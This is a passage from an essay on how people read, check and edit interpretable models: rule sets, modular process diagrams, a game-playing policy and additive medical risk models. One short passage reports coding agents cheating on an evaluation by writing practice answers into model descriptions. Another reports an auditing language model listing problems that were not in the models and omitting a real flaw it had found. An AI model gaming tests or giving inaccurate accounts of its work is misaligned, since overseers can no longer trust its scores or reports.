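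Some participants may have misread the word "and". Someone who invites "friends and colleagues" to a party means anyone who is either a friend or a colleague. A reader who takes a rule in the same way may think that each extra condition widens it, when it narrows it. In a second experiment, the researchers therefore added test questions in which one rule contained two conditions that could not both be true. Among people who passed, the preference for longer rules disappeared for cities (−0.03) but remained for mushrooms (0.28).

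The tougher test also excluded far more people. For mushrooms, the share who failed rose from 13 to 44 per cent, so the second group may also have been more careful in other ways. The platform had already selected these people for accuracy, yet almost half of those who tried the short test failed it. It mainly tested whether they understood "and", a word that every rule base in the earlier cases relied on.

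The researchers relate the remaining preference to a known error of judgement. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, people read about Linda, a bright, outspoken woman with a history of political protest. 85 per cent of them thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. That cannot be true, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but the added detail fits the description. A condition about gills may likewise make a rule sound more like a real account of a poisonous mushroom.

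### Accepting a rule and applying it

These results are consistent with the finding that people take longer over longer decision sets, because the two kinds of experiment measured different things. Fürnkranz and colleagues call one model more *comprehensible* than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases, and more *plausible* if people are more likely to accept it. Their example of a comprehensible but implausible rule is that the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even ones.

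Readers' knowledge of a subject affects which models they accept. Fürnkranz and colleagues recount a study in which Allahyari and Lavesson asked students to compare pairs of models. The students rated larger models as easier to understand when the subject was labour relations, which they probably knew something about, and smaller ones as easier when it was contact lenses, which they probably did not. In an earlier study by Kononenko, doctors rejected a decision tree's rules as too short and preferred an explanation that listed the evidence for and against from every attribute.

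The doctors' preference for more detail may have been a sound criticism of the model rather than a bias, because a short rule can leave out considerations that a specialist knows are important. But neither the students nor the doctors had to show that they could use the version they preferred. Even a correct explanation does not ensure correct use, since people played the longest wins of the Island Game worse after seeing one.

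In recent work, it is still easy to confuse which form of a model people prefer with how well they can use it. Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026), in *How Simple Can It Get?*, began with an equation that predicts loan defaults from 42 features. Every term is visible, but hardly anyone could take in the whole equation. They simplified it step by step, in one version to a sentence listing seven features and whether each should be high or low. They showed the different forms to 36 finance professionals and AI researchers and asked how readable and useful the forms seemed. The respondents found the simpler forms more readable, and their preferred form depended on their profession.

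These opinions about the forms do not show whether a loan officer would reach the right decision with the one she liked best, or which applicants the forms would treat differently. This matters because two forms that look equally simple can disagree. In an example from Lumadjeng and colleagues, three conditions count against an applicant for a credit card: heavy use of existing credit, a short time in work and a low age. A "tally" flags anyone who meets at least two of them. A "scorecard" gives the conditions 5, 3 and 1 points respectively and flags anyone with at least 6. A young applicant who has just started work and uses little credit meets two conditions, so the tally flags her, but she has only 4 points, so the scorecard does not.

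Lumadjeng and colleagues measured the models' behaviour separately and found that the simplified rules could still separate good from bad borrowers fairly well after they had stopped reproducing the original equation's ranking. Someone who reads the short rule to learn how the long equation behaves could therefore be misled, even if the short rule is good.

### Ten lines and six thousand rules

The largest decision sets in the alien experiments had ten lines. Among the sets with separate definitions, the largest had nine, including the definitions. The layout study used 18 rules, the trees had at most 11 leaves, and a separate group's property-price models had two or eight features. GARVAN-ES1 had about 650 rules when it became hard to maintain, and XCON had 6,200.

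If the measured rates of 1.0 to 3.8 seconds a line held for larger rule sets, 500 lines would add about 8 to 32 minutes to each question, which would be tedious but possible. This estimate assumes that the five-hundredth line adds no more time than the tenth, and the experiments provide no evidence for that. People might do better, because they would search for a word instead of reading every line. They might do much worse if the rules formed long chains, because the rates come from decision sets whose lines, apart from the definitions, hardly depended on one another.

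The participants were also beginners, and most finished in less than half an hour. Digital's maintainers trained for months and were familiar with hardware such as disk drives. Their knowledge would have helped them with individual rules, but the experiments do not show how far it would have offset the difficulty of a rule base hundreds of times larger.

The more serious gap is that the participants only read the rules. They did not add a rule, repair one or look for outputs that a change had altered by accident, so the result on intermediate concepts covers reading but not editing. In the 2019 study each defined concept appeared in two places, so changing its meaning would have taken one edit in the version with definitions and two in the version without. In a rule base where fifty rules use "bulky", a definition would avoid many more edits, but a careless edit would also put many more outputs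 at risk. In a fair test, people would make the same change in both versions of a few hundred connected rules, and researchers would count the cases whose outputs changed when they should not have.

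## Process diagrams: tests of splitting a model into modules and levels

Business-process diagrams are bigger than the decision sets about aliens, and their parts depend much more on one another. A port might have a diagram of everything that happens to a container between the ship and the train. In BPMN, a widely used notation, boxes stand for activities, arrows show their order, and diamonds called gateways show where the path divides. An exclusive gateway allows only one branch, such as "if the container is damaged, investigate", while a parallel gateway starts several branches together.

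A large process diagram is a conditional model in graphic form. Managers and software specialists use it to agree on how work should be done, and someone must update it when the work changes. A company can draw the process as one flat diagram or move groups of steps into smaller diagrams called sub-processes. Both versions have the same content, so researchers can compare them to test whether modules help readers.

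### Mixed results

Modelling guides recommended sub-processes long before there was good evidence for them. *Human and automatic modularizations of process models to enhance their comprehension* by Reijers, Mendling and Dijkman (2011) tested them on diagrams from real organisations. The results suggested that sub-processes may help people understand a complex diagram by hiding information they don't need. An earlier report on this work, *On the usefulness of subprocesses in business process models* (2010), reviewed previous research and found no solid evidence of a benefit and no clear criteria for choosing what to put in a sub-process.

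Reijers and colleagues then compared ways for a program to choose the sub-processes. The most promising method chose them by how the steps were connected. Jacob and Froscher grouped rules in a similar way, probably for the same reason: if few connections cross a boundary, a reader should be able to answer most questions without crossing it.

Other experiments gave inconsistent results, and in some, people understood the split version less well. Reijers and Mendling, whose own findings were inconclusive, suggested in 2008 that the effect might depend on the question people were asked. Zugal tested this idea on diagrams with several levels in a 2013 doctoral thesis. The resulting explanation involves two opposing effects. *Abstraction* helps readers by letting them ignore irrelevant modules, but *fragmentation* makes understanding harder when the relevant facts are in different modules, because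 readers have to remember one fact while looking for the next.

### One question inside a module, one across three

A simplified container port, with invented details, shows the difference. Its process has four modules, linked only by the state of the container and its computer record:

| Module | Starts when | Steps, in order | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | the papers arrive | check the papers, create a record | the record is open |
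| Offloading | the ship docks | lift the container, put it on a truck | the container is on a truck |
| Scanning | the container is on a truck and its record is open | drive to the scanner, scan | the container is cleared or held |
| Loading | the container is cleared | drive to the railway, load | the container is on a train |

Suppose an inspector asks whether the driver goes to the scanner before the scan. The Scanning module contains the whole answer, so the inspector can ignore the other three modules.

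She then asks whether a container could leave by train if nobody had checked its papers. Loading requires a cleared container, so she has to find out which module clears containers. Scanning does, but it requires an open record, and Registration opens a record only after someone has checked the papers. The answer is no, but to reach it she had to read three modules and remember "cleared" and then "open record" as she moved between them. She also has to at least glance at Offloading to make sure that no other module can clear a container.

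Suppose the port wants to save time, so an editor changes Offloading to count containers from trusted shippers as cleared as soon as they are on a truck. These containers can now leave by train before anyone has checked their papers. The other three modules haven't changed, and the edit looks sensible to someone who reads only Offloading. The courier's fifth rule caused the same kind of problem, but here the module boundary makes it easier to miss.

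### The cost of crossing a boundary

Schreiber, Abbad-Andaloussi and Weber (2024), in *On the cognitive and behavioral effects of abstraction and fragmentation*, measured this difficulty with a larger diagram of a container port. It had 41 activities in six modules, each with six to eight activities and two to four gateways. As in the example, the modules were linked by the states of shared objects, such as the container. Three more diagrams showed the states each object could pass through.

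The 46 participants were mostly researchers and students in computing or business informatics, with some from industry. About two in five had never worked with process models, so everyone first had an introduction and a practice quiz. They then judged eight statements about pairs of activities. Four concerned activities in the same module, for example that staff must enter the container's details before creating its record. The other four concerned activities in different modules, for example that staff must drive the container to the scanning platform before attaching a shock sensor. Both sets covered whether one activity had to come first, whether the two could happen in parallel or excluded each other, and whether they could repeat.

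An eye tracker recorded where people looked. The researchers defined search time as the time until a person had looked at both activities, and inference time as the rest.

| Average | Both activities in one module | Activities in two modules |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 97.8% | 73.9% |
| Total time | 54 seconds | 118 seconds |
| Search | 28 seconds | 45 seconds |
| Inference | 25 seconds | 78 seconds |
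| Difficulty, from 0 (very easy) to 4 (very difficult) | 0.6 | 1.9 |

(The search and inference times leave out two people whose eye movements the tracker could not record properly.)

The difference in accuracy is larger than it looks, because a person who guessed would be right half the time. If people either worked out the answer or guessed at random, they worked out about 96 per cent of the one-module answers and 48 per cent of the two-module ones. No participant was more accurate on the two-module questions, and 44 of the 46 took longer over them.

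Most of the extra time came after people had found both activities. Search took 17 seconds longer and inference 53 seconds longer, so a tool that only highlighted the two activities would probably remove the smaller part of the delay. But some of the time the researchers counted as inference may have been spent searching, because someone who has found "drive to the railway" and "check the papers" still has to look for the states that connect them. Schreiber and colleagues suggest linking the modules to make navigation easier, but note that nobody has established how much such links help.

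Nobody in the experiment saw a flat version of the diagram, so the results don't show that splitting it made it harder to read. Two activities in different modules may also be far apart in a flat drawing, with more conditions between them, so questions about them might be hard in either version. The benefit of abstraction was also an assumption. People did very well on the one-module questions, but they might have done nearly as well with one big diagram.

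Two features of the set-up probably added to the effort of moving between diagrams. The software showed only one diagram at a time, so people could not view two modules side by side. The researchers also told participants to read the diagrams afresh for each question rather than build up an understanding of the whole process. This made the eye-tracking data easier to interpret, but a port manager would build up that understanding. After a few months she would know that "cleared" means someone has checked the papers, and could answer the inspector without opening a diagram.

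The gap is still large, given that the diagram had only 41 activities and the questions crossed only one boundary. Schreiber and colleagues expect it to widen as models grow and their parts become more connected, but they have not tested this. The gap matters for the earlier cases because the side effects of an edit are often in another module. Under RIME, an XCON maintainer could find the rule to change within one module, but still had to cross module boundaries to check for long-range interactions.

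### How many levels?

The port experiment used modules placed side by side. A company can also arrange modules in levels, where a box in the top diagram opens into a more detailed diagram, whose boxes may open in turn. Schreiber and colleagues think their findings probably apply to levels too, and say the findings are consistent with Zugal's.

Levels make it possible to keep every diagram small, but smaller diagrams require more of them. Suppose a process has 64 steps and every diagram has the same number of boxes:

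| Boxes in each diagram | Levels | Diagrams | Most diagrams on the route between two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 2 | 9 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 21 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | 63 | 11 |

The last column assumes that a reader goes up from one step to the first diagram that covers both steps, then down to the other step. Diagrams with four boxes each are easy to take in, but answering a question about two distant steps can require reading five of them. The best depth therefore depends on how often people ask such questions, which differs between a clerk who looks up the next step and an auditor who checks the whole process.

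These experiments don't support any particular number of levels or settle how big a module should be. Published recommendations for the size of a sub-process range from 5–7 elements to 50. Shapiro's structured induction produced four levels of chess trees, but the number came from how the expert's questions happened to divide, and nobody tried the same endgame with three levels or five.

### Four rules above three neural networks

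Splitting can also make a model look simpler than it is, if people count only the top level. A recent example is NEXUS, a system for playing video games that Emunds, Blüml and colleagues (2026) describe in *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making*. One of its games is Seaquest, in which the player steers a submarine, shoots enemies, rescues divers and has to surface before the oxygen runs out. The top layer of NEXUS chooses among three skills with a short decision list:

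1. If oxygen is low or all the divers are aboard, surface.
2. Otherwise, if an enemy is close, fight.
3. Otherwise, if there is a diver to rescue, rescue the diver.
4. Otherwise, fight.

A separate neural network chooses the moves for each skill. The networks learned by trial and error, each with its own reward. A language model drafted the rules and rewards from the game's manual, and the researchers then corrected them, for instance by setting thresholds and reordering priorities.

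Emunds and colleagues compare this with NUDGE, an earlier system whose rules choose the moves directly. They also count a second version of NEXUS, in which the rules only narrow down the choice of skill:

| Seaquest policy | Rules | Conditions | Average checks per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| NUDGE | 16 | 46 | 23.6 |
| NEXUS, rules choose the skill | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| NEXUS, rules narrow the choice | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |

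The average number of checks exaggerates the difference. For NUDGE, the researchers assumed that a reader checks every condition of each rule that fails. But the conditions are joined by "and", so a reader can stop at the first false one. If the first condition checked in each failing rule were always false, the average would be 10.4. The researchers allowed this kind of shortcut for NEXUS, where a reader who knows that oxygen is low needn't count the divers. Both averages also treat every outcome as equally common, although fighting is by far the most common activity in the game.

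NEXUS has 4 rules to NUDGE's 16 because its count leaves out the details of how to carry out each skill. Two of NUDGE's rules send the submarine up when oxygen is low or all the divers are aboard, and NEXUS keeps both conditions in its first rule. NUDGE's other 14 rules cover how to fire, aim, dodge and reach a diver. One of them, paraphrased, is to fire to the right if a visible enemy is at the same depth, the submarine is to its left, and the submarine faces right. NEXUS replaces these 14 rules with two named skills, "fight" and "rescue the diver", and leaves the details to neural networks. Writing those skills as rules like NUDGE's would add 14 rules to the existing 4, making 18. A reader of Shapiro's chess rules could find out what "double attack" meant by opening its tree, but a reader who opens "fight" finds the weights of a neural network.

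Readers can answer some questions well from the top layer. If the submarine surfaces with an enemy nearby, they can see that the first rule takes priority over the second. But whether the submarine can run out of oxygen on the way up depends on the threshold for "low" and on how the surfacing network steers. That question involves more than the top layer, and readers can't answer it by reading.

The second version of NEXUS shows even more clearly that a rule count can mislead. It has fewer rules and conditions than the first version, but a reader can predict less from them. The rules always allow fighting, allow a rescue if there is a diver, and allow surfacing if oxygen is low or all the divers are aboard. If oxygen is low and a diver is nearby, the rules allow all three skills, and another neural network chooses among them.

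Emunds and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They say their counts cover only the top layer, the choice in the second version is only partly interpretable, and their claims concern why the system selects a skill, not how it carries out that skill. The design also has advantages besides readability. The four-rule version rescued about 12 divers per game on average, compared with about 4 for NUDGE.

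Their claim about readers is weaker. They describe the top layer as well within the limits of human working memory, citing Miller's seven plus or minus two, but leave user testing for future work. Miller's figure is not evidence that someone could predict what the submarine will do or safely change a rule. People could probably follow four short rules without the theory. A more useful test would have them say which skill comes next, what the submarine will do with it, and what would change if the second rule came first. The last two answers depend on the networks as well as the rules.

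## Additive medical models: inspecting one term at a time

Readers of the port's process diagrams did much worse when an answer depended on two modules instead of one. A generalised additive model avoids many such questions because its parts work independently. Each part turns one feature of a case, such as a patient's age, into a number, and the model adds up the numbers. Doctors can therefore check the model one part at a time. If a part is a curve made of steps, each step works like a small rule, such as "if the patient is 86, add 0.35", although the model isn't a rule base.

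### Adding up one patient's risk

For a yes-or-no outcome such as death, the model calculates a score:

*s* = β₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

Here β₀ is a starting value and each *f*ⱼ is the curve for one feature. Each *f*ᵢⱼ is an optional pair term, for two features whose effects depend on each other. The score is in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of death divided by the chance of survival. A second formula turns it into a probability:

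*p* = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ)

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a model of this kind that predicts deaths from pneumonia. One of its pair terms combines age and cancer, because cancer adds most to the risk of the youngest patients. The patient below is invented. The contributions for age and fever are roughly the pneumonia model's, but those for asthma and the pair term are made up.

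| Term | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Starting value (a risk of about 10%) | −2.20 |
| Age 86 | +0.35 |
| Temperature above 41.5 °C | +1.00 |
| Asthma | −0.30 |
| Age and breathing rate together | +0.10 |
| All other terms | 0.00 |
| Total | −1.05 |

A score of −1.05 corresponds to a 26 per cent risk of death. A reader can add up the contributions by hand, but mistakes are easy to make. *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (2026) works through an invented case with contributions of −0.36, 0.13 and 0.25. It gives the total as −0.02, just low enough to predict "no", but the printed contributions add up to +0.02, which would predict "yes".

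### Why a term can serve as a module

Suppose a doctor decides that asthma should not lower the risk and sets that term to zero. The patient's score rises to −0.75, a risk of 32 per cent. Patients without asthma keep their old scores. The edit cannot change any other term, whereas the courier's fifth rule changed which other rules took effect. The doctor knows whose scores will change and by how much in log-odds, but the change in probability depends on the rest of the score. The same edit raises a 5 per cent risk only to 6.6 per cent.

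Caruana and colleagues also shift each curve so that its average contribution across the training patients is zero. Deleting a curve therefore doesn't change the average score.

An additive model can be far smaller than the equivalent rules. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) explains that an additive model with stepped curves can be rewritten as a decision tree with at most one level for each feature. With ten features of five steps each, the additive model needs 50 numbers and a starting value. The full tree could have 5¹⁰ end points, or about 9.8 million, though many branches may stop early.

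Terms for pairs of features add to what a reader must inspect. The pneumonia model has 46 features, which make 1,035 possible pairs. Caruana and colleagues kept only 10 of those pairs, so the model has 56 terms.

### The asthma curve

In the mid-1990s, an earlier project tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions. But a rule-learning program trained on the same kind of data produced a rule that linked asthma with a lower risk of death. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A model that used this pattern to decide on admissions might send home patients who needed intensive care.

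The project's members could delete the rule, and they knew several ways to correct a neural network for asthma. They rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else needed correcting. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have done well only because they received more care. The members chose logistic regression instead, a simple additive model in which each term is a straight line.

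Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with records of 14,199 patients. Given one patient who died and one who survived, their model gave the higher risk to the one who died about 85.8 per cent of the time, compared with 84.3 per cent for logistic regression. The asthma curve again showed a lower risk. They proposed deleting the curve or having an expert redraw it so that asthma raised the risk.

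They also found two similar curves that the earlier project had missed, for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The heart rate curve led them to notice that no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, apparently because staff had entered every normal rate as zero.

Inspecting the whole model revealed errors that no single patient's prediction would have shown. But the readers were experts in the method who already knew about asthma, and Caruana and colleagues did not test whether other doctors would have spotted the problem. Setting the asthma term to zero treats asthma as harmless, and the data could not supply the right value because the records contain few patients with asthma who went without intensive care.

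### Six terms out of 4,456

The second model in the same paper predicts which patients will be back in hospital within 30 days of going home. Caruana and colleagues trained it on 195,901 patients with 3,956 features each, and it has 4,456 terms. At a minute a term, reading them all would take 74 hours. The researchers instead showed three patients and, for each, the six terms that raised the patient's predicted risk the most.

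One high-risk patient had been admitted 19 times in the past year, and another had received several cancer drugs. These are sensible reasons to expect readmission, but the six terms shown below leave out much of the model's prediction. The last column starts from the average readmission rate of 8.9 per cent and includes only those six terms.

| Patient | Model's prediction | Total of the six terms | Risk from those six alone |
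|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.3% | +1.49 | 30% |
| 2 | 92.6% | +1.54 | 31% |
| 3 | 8.7% | +0.20 | 11% |

For the first two patients, six terms accounted for less than a third of the rise in log-odds, and the other 4,450 terms accounted for the rest. Caruana and colleagues acknowledge that six terms do not fully explain a prediction, and say that often fewer than 100 terms are relevant to any one patient.

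The order of the list is a bigger problem than its length. The terms are sorted from those that raise the risk most to those that lower it most, so a reader who sees only the top misses the terms that lower it. For the third patient, the hidden terms together lowered the score by about 0.22. The asthma error was a term that wrongly lowered the risk, so it would be near the bottom of a list like this, and the patients it endangered would appear to be at low risk.

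For reading a whole model, Caruana and colleagues suggest ordering the terms in other ways, such as by how much accuracy falls when each term is removed. This ordering ranks a term low if it affects few patients, even if it makes their predictions badly wrong. It also ranks a misleading term higher, because the term helps predict the recorded outcomes.

### Redrawing a curve

*Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning* (2025), which uses additive models to find storm clouds in satellite images, points out that editing a bad curve replaces only the scores stored for one feature. GAM Changer, a tool that Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022) describe in *Interpretability, Then What?*, lets people edit curves without writing code. The user selects part of a curve and can drag it up or down, draw a straight line across it, level it with its neighbour or set it to zero. GAM Changer can also make the selected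 part rise or fall steadily while changing it as little as possible.

A physician on the team used it on a model for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, trained on 26,564 children. The curve for temperature had a peak at about 35.6 °C. The team replaced the peak with a straight line because there was no physiological reason for a child at that temperature to be at more risk than a slightly colder one. On the curve for breathing rate, they used the gentler tool because a straight line would have removed a flat stretch that covers many children with asthma or bronchiolitis, who breathe fast but are unlikely to need treatment for sepsis.

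GAM Changer has three main safeguards. The first panel recalculates accuracy after each edit, for all patients, for those in the selected part of the curve, or for a group such as women. The second compares the affected patients with everyone else and lists the features on which they differ most. The third stores every version with a note, so users can undo an edit or explain it to an auditor. Users must also review every edit before saving.

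The team tried these panels on the pneumonia model, whose curve for age dropped sharply after 100. They raised the model's risk estimate for the oldest patients to match that for slightly younger ones. Accuracy fell by 0.0004, or two patients in the sample of 5,000. But the edit affected only 28 patients, so those two were 7 per cent of the affected group. The second panel showed that the affected patients were disproportionately women.

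Accuracy on past cases doesn't reliably show whether such an edit is right. Ripple-down rules preserve earlier results by checking each local edit against stored cases, but here the stored cases are the source of the error. Patients with asthma did survive more often in those records, so the dangerous version of the model would score better on them.

Some bumps in a curve may be accidents. *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (2023) examined a sudden dip in the curve for a measure of oxygen in the blood. Among 10,000 sampled models that fitted the data about equally well, 7,012 had a downward jump at the same point, and some of the others had an upward one. Only about one patient in 8,000 had a value there, so there was little evidence for either direction. A doctor who sees only one model may try to explain such a dip, even though little would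 be lost by smoothing it out.

Evidence from users is limited. Wang and colleagues watched seven data scientists use GAM Changer for about an hour each on a model of loan repayments. The researchers had recruited them through the website of a library for building additive models, and all seven already built such models at work. They rated the tool an average of 6.14 out of 7 for ease of use and 7 for enjoyment. Nobody measured whether their edits improved the model. The research team made the sepsis edits and had not yet studied the edited model in a hospital.

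The seven also disagreed about what to change. The model gave lower scores to applicants with almost no debt. Five thought this made sense, since such people may have little experience of borrowing. Two of those five raised the scores anyway, and another would not do so without asking a finance expert.

### When two curves share an effect

One of the two who raised the scores argued that other features, such as the number of open accounts, would still capture inexperience. They might do so only partly, because the model learned all its curves together. The curve for debt may have captured some of the effect of inexperience, leaving the curve for accounts too flat, and editing the debt curve does not adjust the accounts curve.

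An invented example with two blood tests shows how this can go wrong. Tests A and B both measure kidney trouble, and almost every patient with a high result on one has a high result on the other. Suppose two high results should add 0.6 to the risk score. A model that adds 0.3 for each test and a model that adds 0.9 for A and subtracts 0.3 for B fit the training data almost equally well, and the program happens to learn the second. A doctor sees that the model lowers the score for a high result on B, which contradicts medical knowledge, and sets that term to zero.

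| Patient | Contribution before the edit | Contribution after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Both tests high (common) | +0.9 − 0.3 = +0.6 | +0.9 |
| Only test A high (rare) | +0.9 | +0.9 |
| Only test B high (rare) | −0.3 | 0 |

The edit improves predictions for the rare patients with a high result on B alone. But it overstates the risk for the more common patients with high results on both A and B, because the curve for B, which looked wrong, was correcting the curve for A. For one of these common patients with a starting value of −2.2 and no other contributions, the predicted risk rises from 17 to 21 per cent.

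Correlation between features can also make an edit incomplete. If the model had split the misleading asthma effect between "has asthma" and "uses an inhaler", deleting the first term would leave the second term's share of the effect in the model. The readmission model has this kind of overlap, since four of the six terms shown for the first patient are counts of hospital admissions, over three months, six months, a year and the patient's whole history.

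Retraining after removing a feature lets the other curves adjust, but the doctor has not approved the adjusted curves. Caruana and colleagues warn that some of the remaining curves would change. An editor can use GAM Changer's list of correlated features to decide which other curves to look at. But the list is based on how patients are distributed and does not show whether two curves offset each other. To check that, the editor has to read both curves and combine information from different modules again.

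### Seeing the weights and missing the mistake

Even a correct and visible model may not help someone judge a single case. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this on 3,800 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a model that added a fixed amount for each unit of a feature, such as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. The model used either two features or eight. Some participants saw the amounts, while others saw only the predicted price. All versions gave the same prediction for most of the flats.

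People who saw the two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict, while those who saw the eight-feature model were worse even than people whose model was hidden. This fits the idea that visible terms help only while a person can combine them. But seeing the two-feature model did not lead people to follow it more closely than a hidden eight-feature one, although on ordinary flats they would have done better to accept the two-feature model's price.

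The researchers also included a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, so its predicted price was much too high. The four experiments tested how far people corrected such mistakes.

| Experiment | People | What was different | Effect of seeing the weights on correcting the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | harmful |
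| 2 | 750 | prices a tenth as high | harmful |
| 3 | 1,000 | people priced every flat themselves before seeing the model | no clear effect |
| 4 | 800 | half the people saw a warning that the flat was unusual | harmful without the warning, no clear effect with it |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the numbers on the screen distracted people from the odd features of the flat they were pricing. The fourth experiment supports this, since a one-line warning closed the gap. The participants were not property experts, and nobody asked them to look for faults in the model. The researchers were inspecting the model, and the visible weights helped them see that bathrooms counted for too much. They then invented the flat to exploit this fault.

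The eight-feature model also had a negative weight for the total number of rooms, which offset its weights for bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that some participants took the negative weight for an error, as the doctor did with test B.

### Fewer terms, or a program to read them

One way to make an additive model easier to read is to make it smaller. A learning program can penalize each step in a curve, so that it keeps only the steps that improve predictions enough. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) proposes training a full additive model first, then removing or adding terms on an expert's advice, even if accuracy falls. In their benchmark, Billa and colleagues found that methods designed to keep models small took much longer to train. Additive models built by boosting, the method used for most models in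 this section, were among the most accurate at predicting quantities. For yes-or-no outcomes such as death, no method was consistently best.

The other approach is to let a language model read the terms and report to a person. In *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models* (2024), GPT-4 described one curve at a time and then summarised the descriptions, so the whole model never had to fit into a single prompt. In *Agentic-imodels* (2026), Singh, Tan and colleagues had coding agents redesign the models for language models to read. The researchers scored each design by asking a language model up to 200 questions, which it had to answer from the printed description alone. On questions the agents had not seen, one new additive design scored 69 per cent, compared with 49 per cent for a standard boosted additive model.

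Some of the agents cheated by writing answers to the practice questions into the description. Designs that involve no cheating can still mislead readers, because some print a simplified version of what they calculate. One prints a single slope for a feature but predicts with a more detailed curve. If very low and very high temperatures are both dangerous, the best single slope may be close to zero, and a reader would conclude that temperature hardly matters. Another design avoids this by printing a slope only when a straight line fits the curve well, and a short table otherwise.

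In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) tested how well GPT-6 Astra, a current language model, finds flaws in prediction models. They trained eight models, some of them additive, on records from a large stroke trial and made 24 copies, each with one planted flaw. In one type of flaw, a known risk factor lowered the predicted risk, much as asthma did. GPT-6 Astra could not see the models' terms and had to work out each model from its predictions. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 attempts and listed it first in 68.

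GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems. It listed an average of 22.5 problems per attempt for the boosted additive models. Across all the models, 60 per cent of the reports Liu and Yang could check failed their test, mostly because the effect was real but small. About 15 per cent of the checkable reports described something they could not find in the model. When auditing a model with no planted flaw, GPT-6 Astra usually still listed problems, and the first one was often not in the model. A doctor therefore can't assume that the top item is a real fault. The formulas GPT-6 Astra wrote to describe the models were very accurate but typically had 128 terms, so they too would need summarising.

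### Finding out what a summary left out

GPT-6 Astra missed only one flaw, a reversed risk factor in a logistic regression, the simplest kind of model in the test. It missed the flaw in all three attempts, so comparing repeated answers would not have exposed the omission. Its formulas for the logistic regressions were almost exact on average, which suggests that it included the reversed term in its formula but left it out of its list of problems. A script that Liu and Yang wrote found all 24 flaws, but they had given it the three types of flaw and a list of known risk factors. They recommend that a program check each reported problem before a person reads it, which catches false alarms but not omissions.

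A summary can leave out an important term and still predict well. Suppose a term adds 1 to the score of one patient in a thousand, and the scores of all patients have a variance of 1. A summary without that term can still account for 99.9 per cent of the variation, but it underestimates those patients' odds of dying by a factor of 2.7. A summary may also match a model's predictions closely while relying on different variables, as Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026) warn in *Interpreting Random Forests*, which compared 12 ways of replacing a large collection of decision trees with something simpler. With kidney tests A and B, for example, a summary that mentioned only A could be right about nearly everyone.

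Additive models make it easy to calculate what a summary leaves out. For any patient, a program can add up the terms that the summary names and compare the total with the model's score. For the first readmission patient, the named terms give a risk of 30 per cent and the full model gives 93, so a reader would know that something big was missing. For the third patient, the two figures are 11 and 9 per cent, but the summary could still omit large terms that cancel out. The program should therefore total the omitted terms that raise the risk separately from those that lower it, and list the largest of each. It can repeat this for every patient on file and report whose treatment would change if the model used only the terms in the summary.

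These checks find large terms, but a small term can also matter if it is wrong. An asthma term of −0.3 might fall below any sensible cut-off and still lead to a patient who needs a hospital bed being sent home. To catch it, a doctor could ask for a list of every illness that lowers the predicted risk, however slightly. In the pneumonia model, that list would have included asthma, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain.
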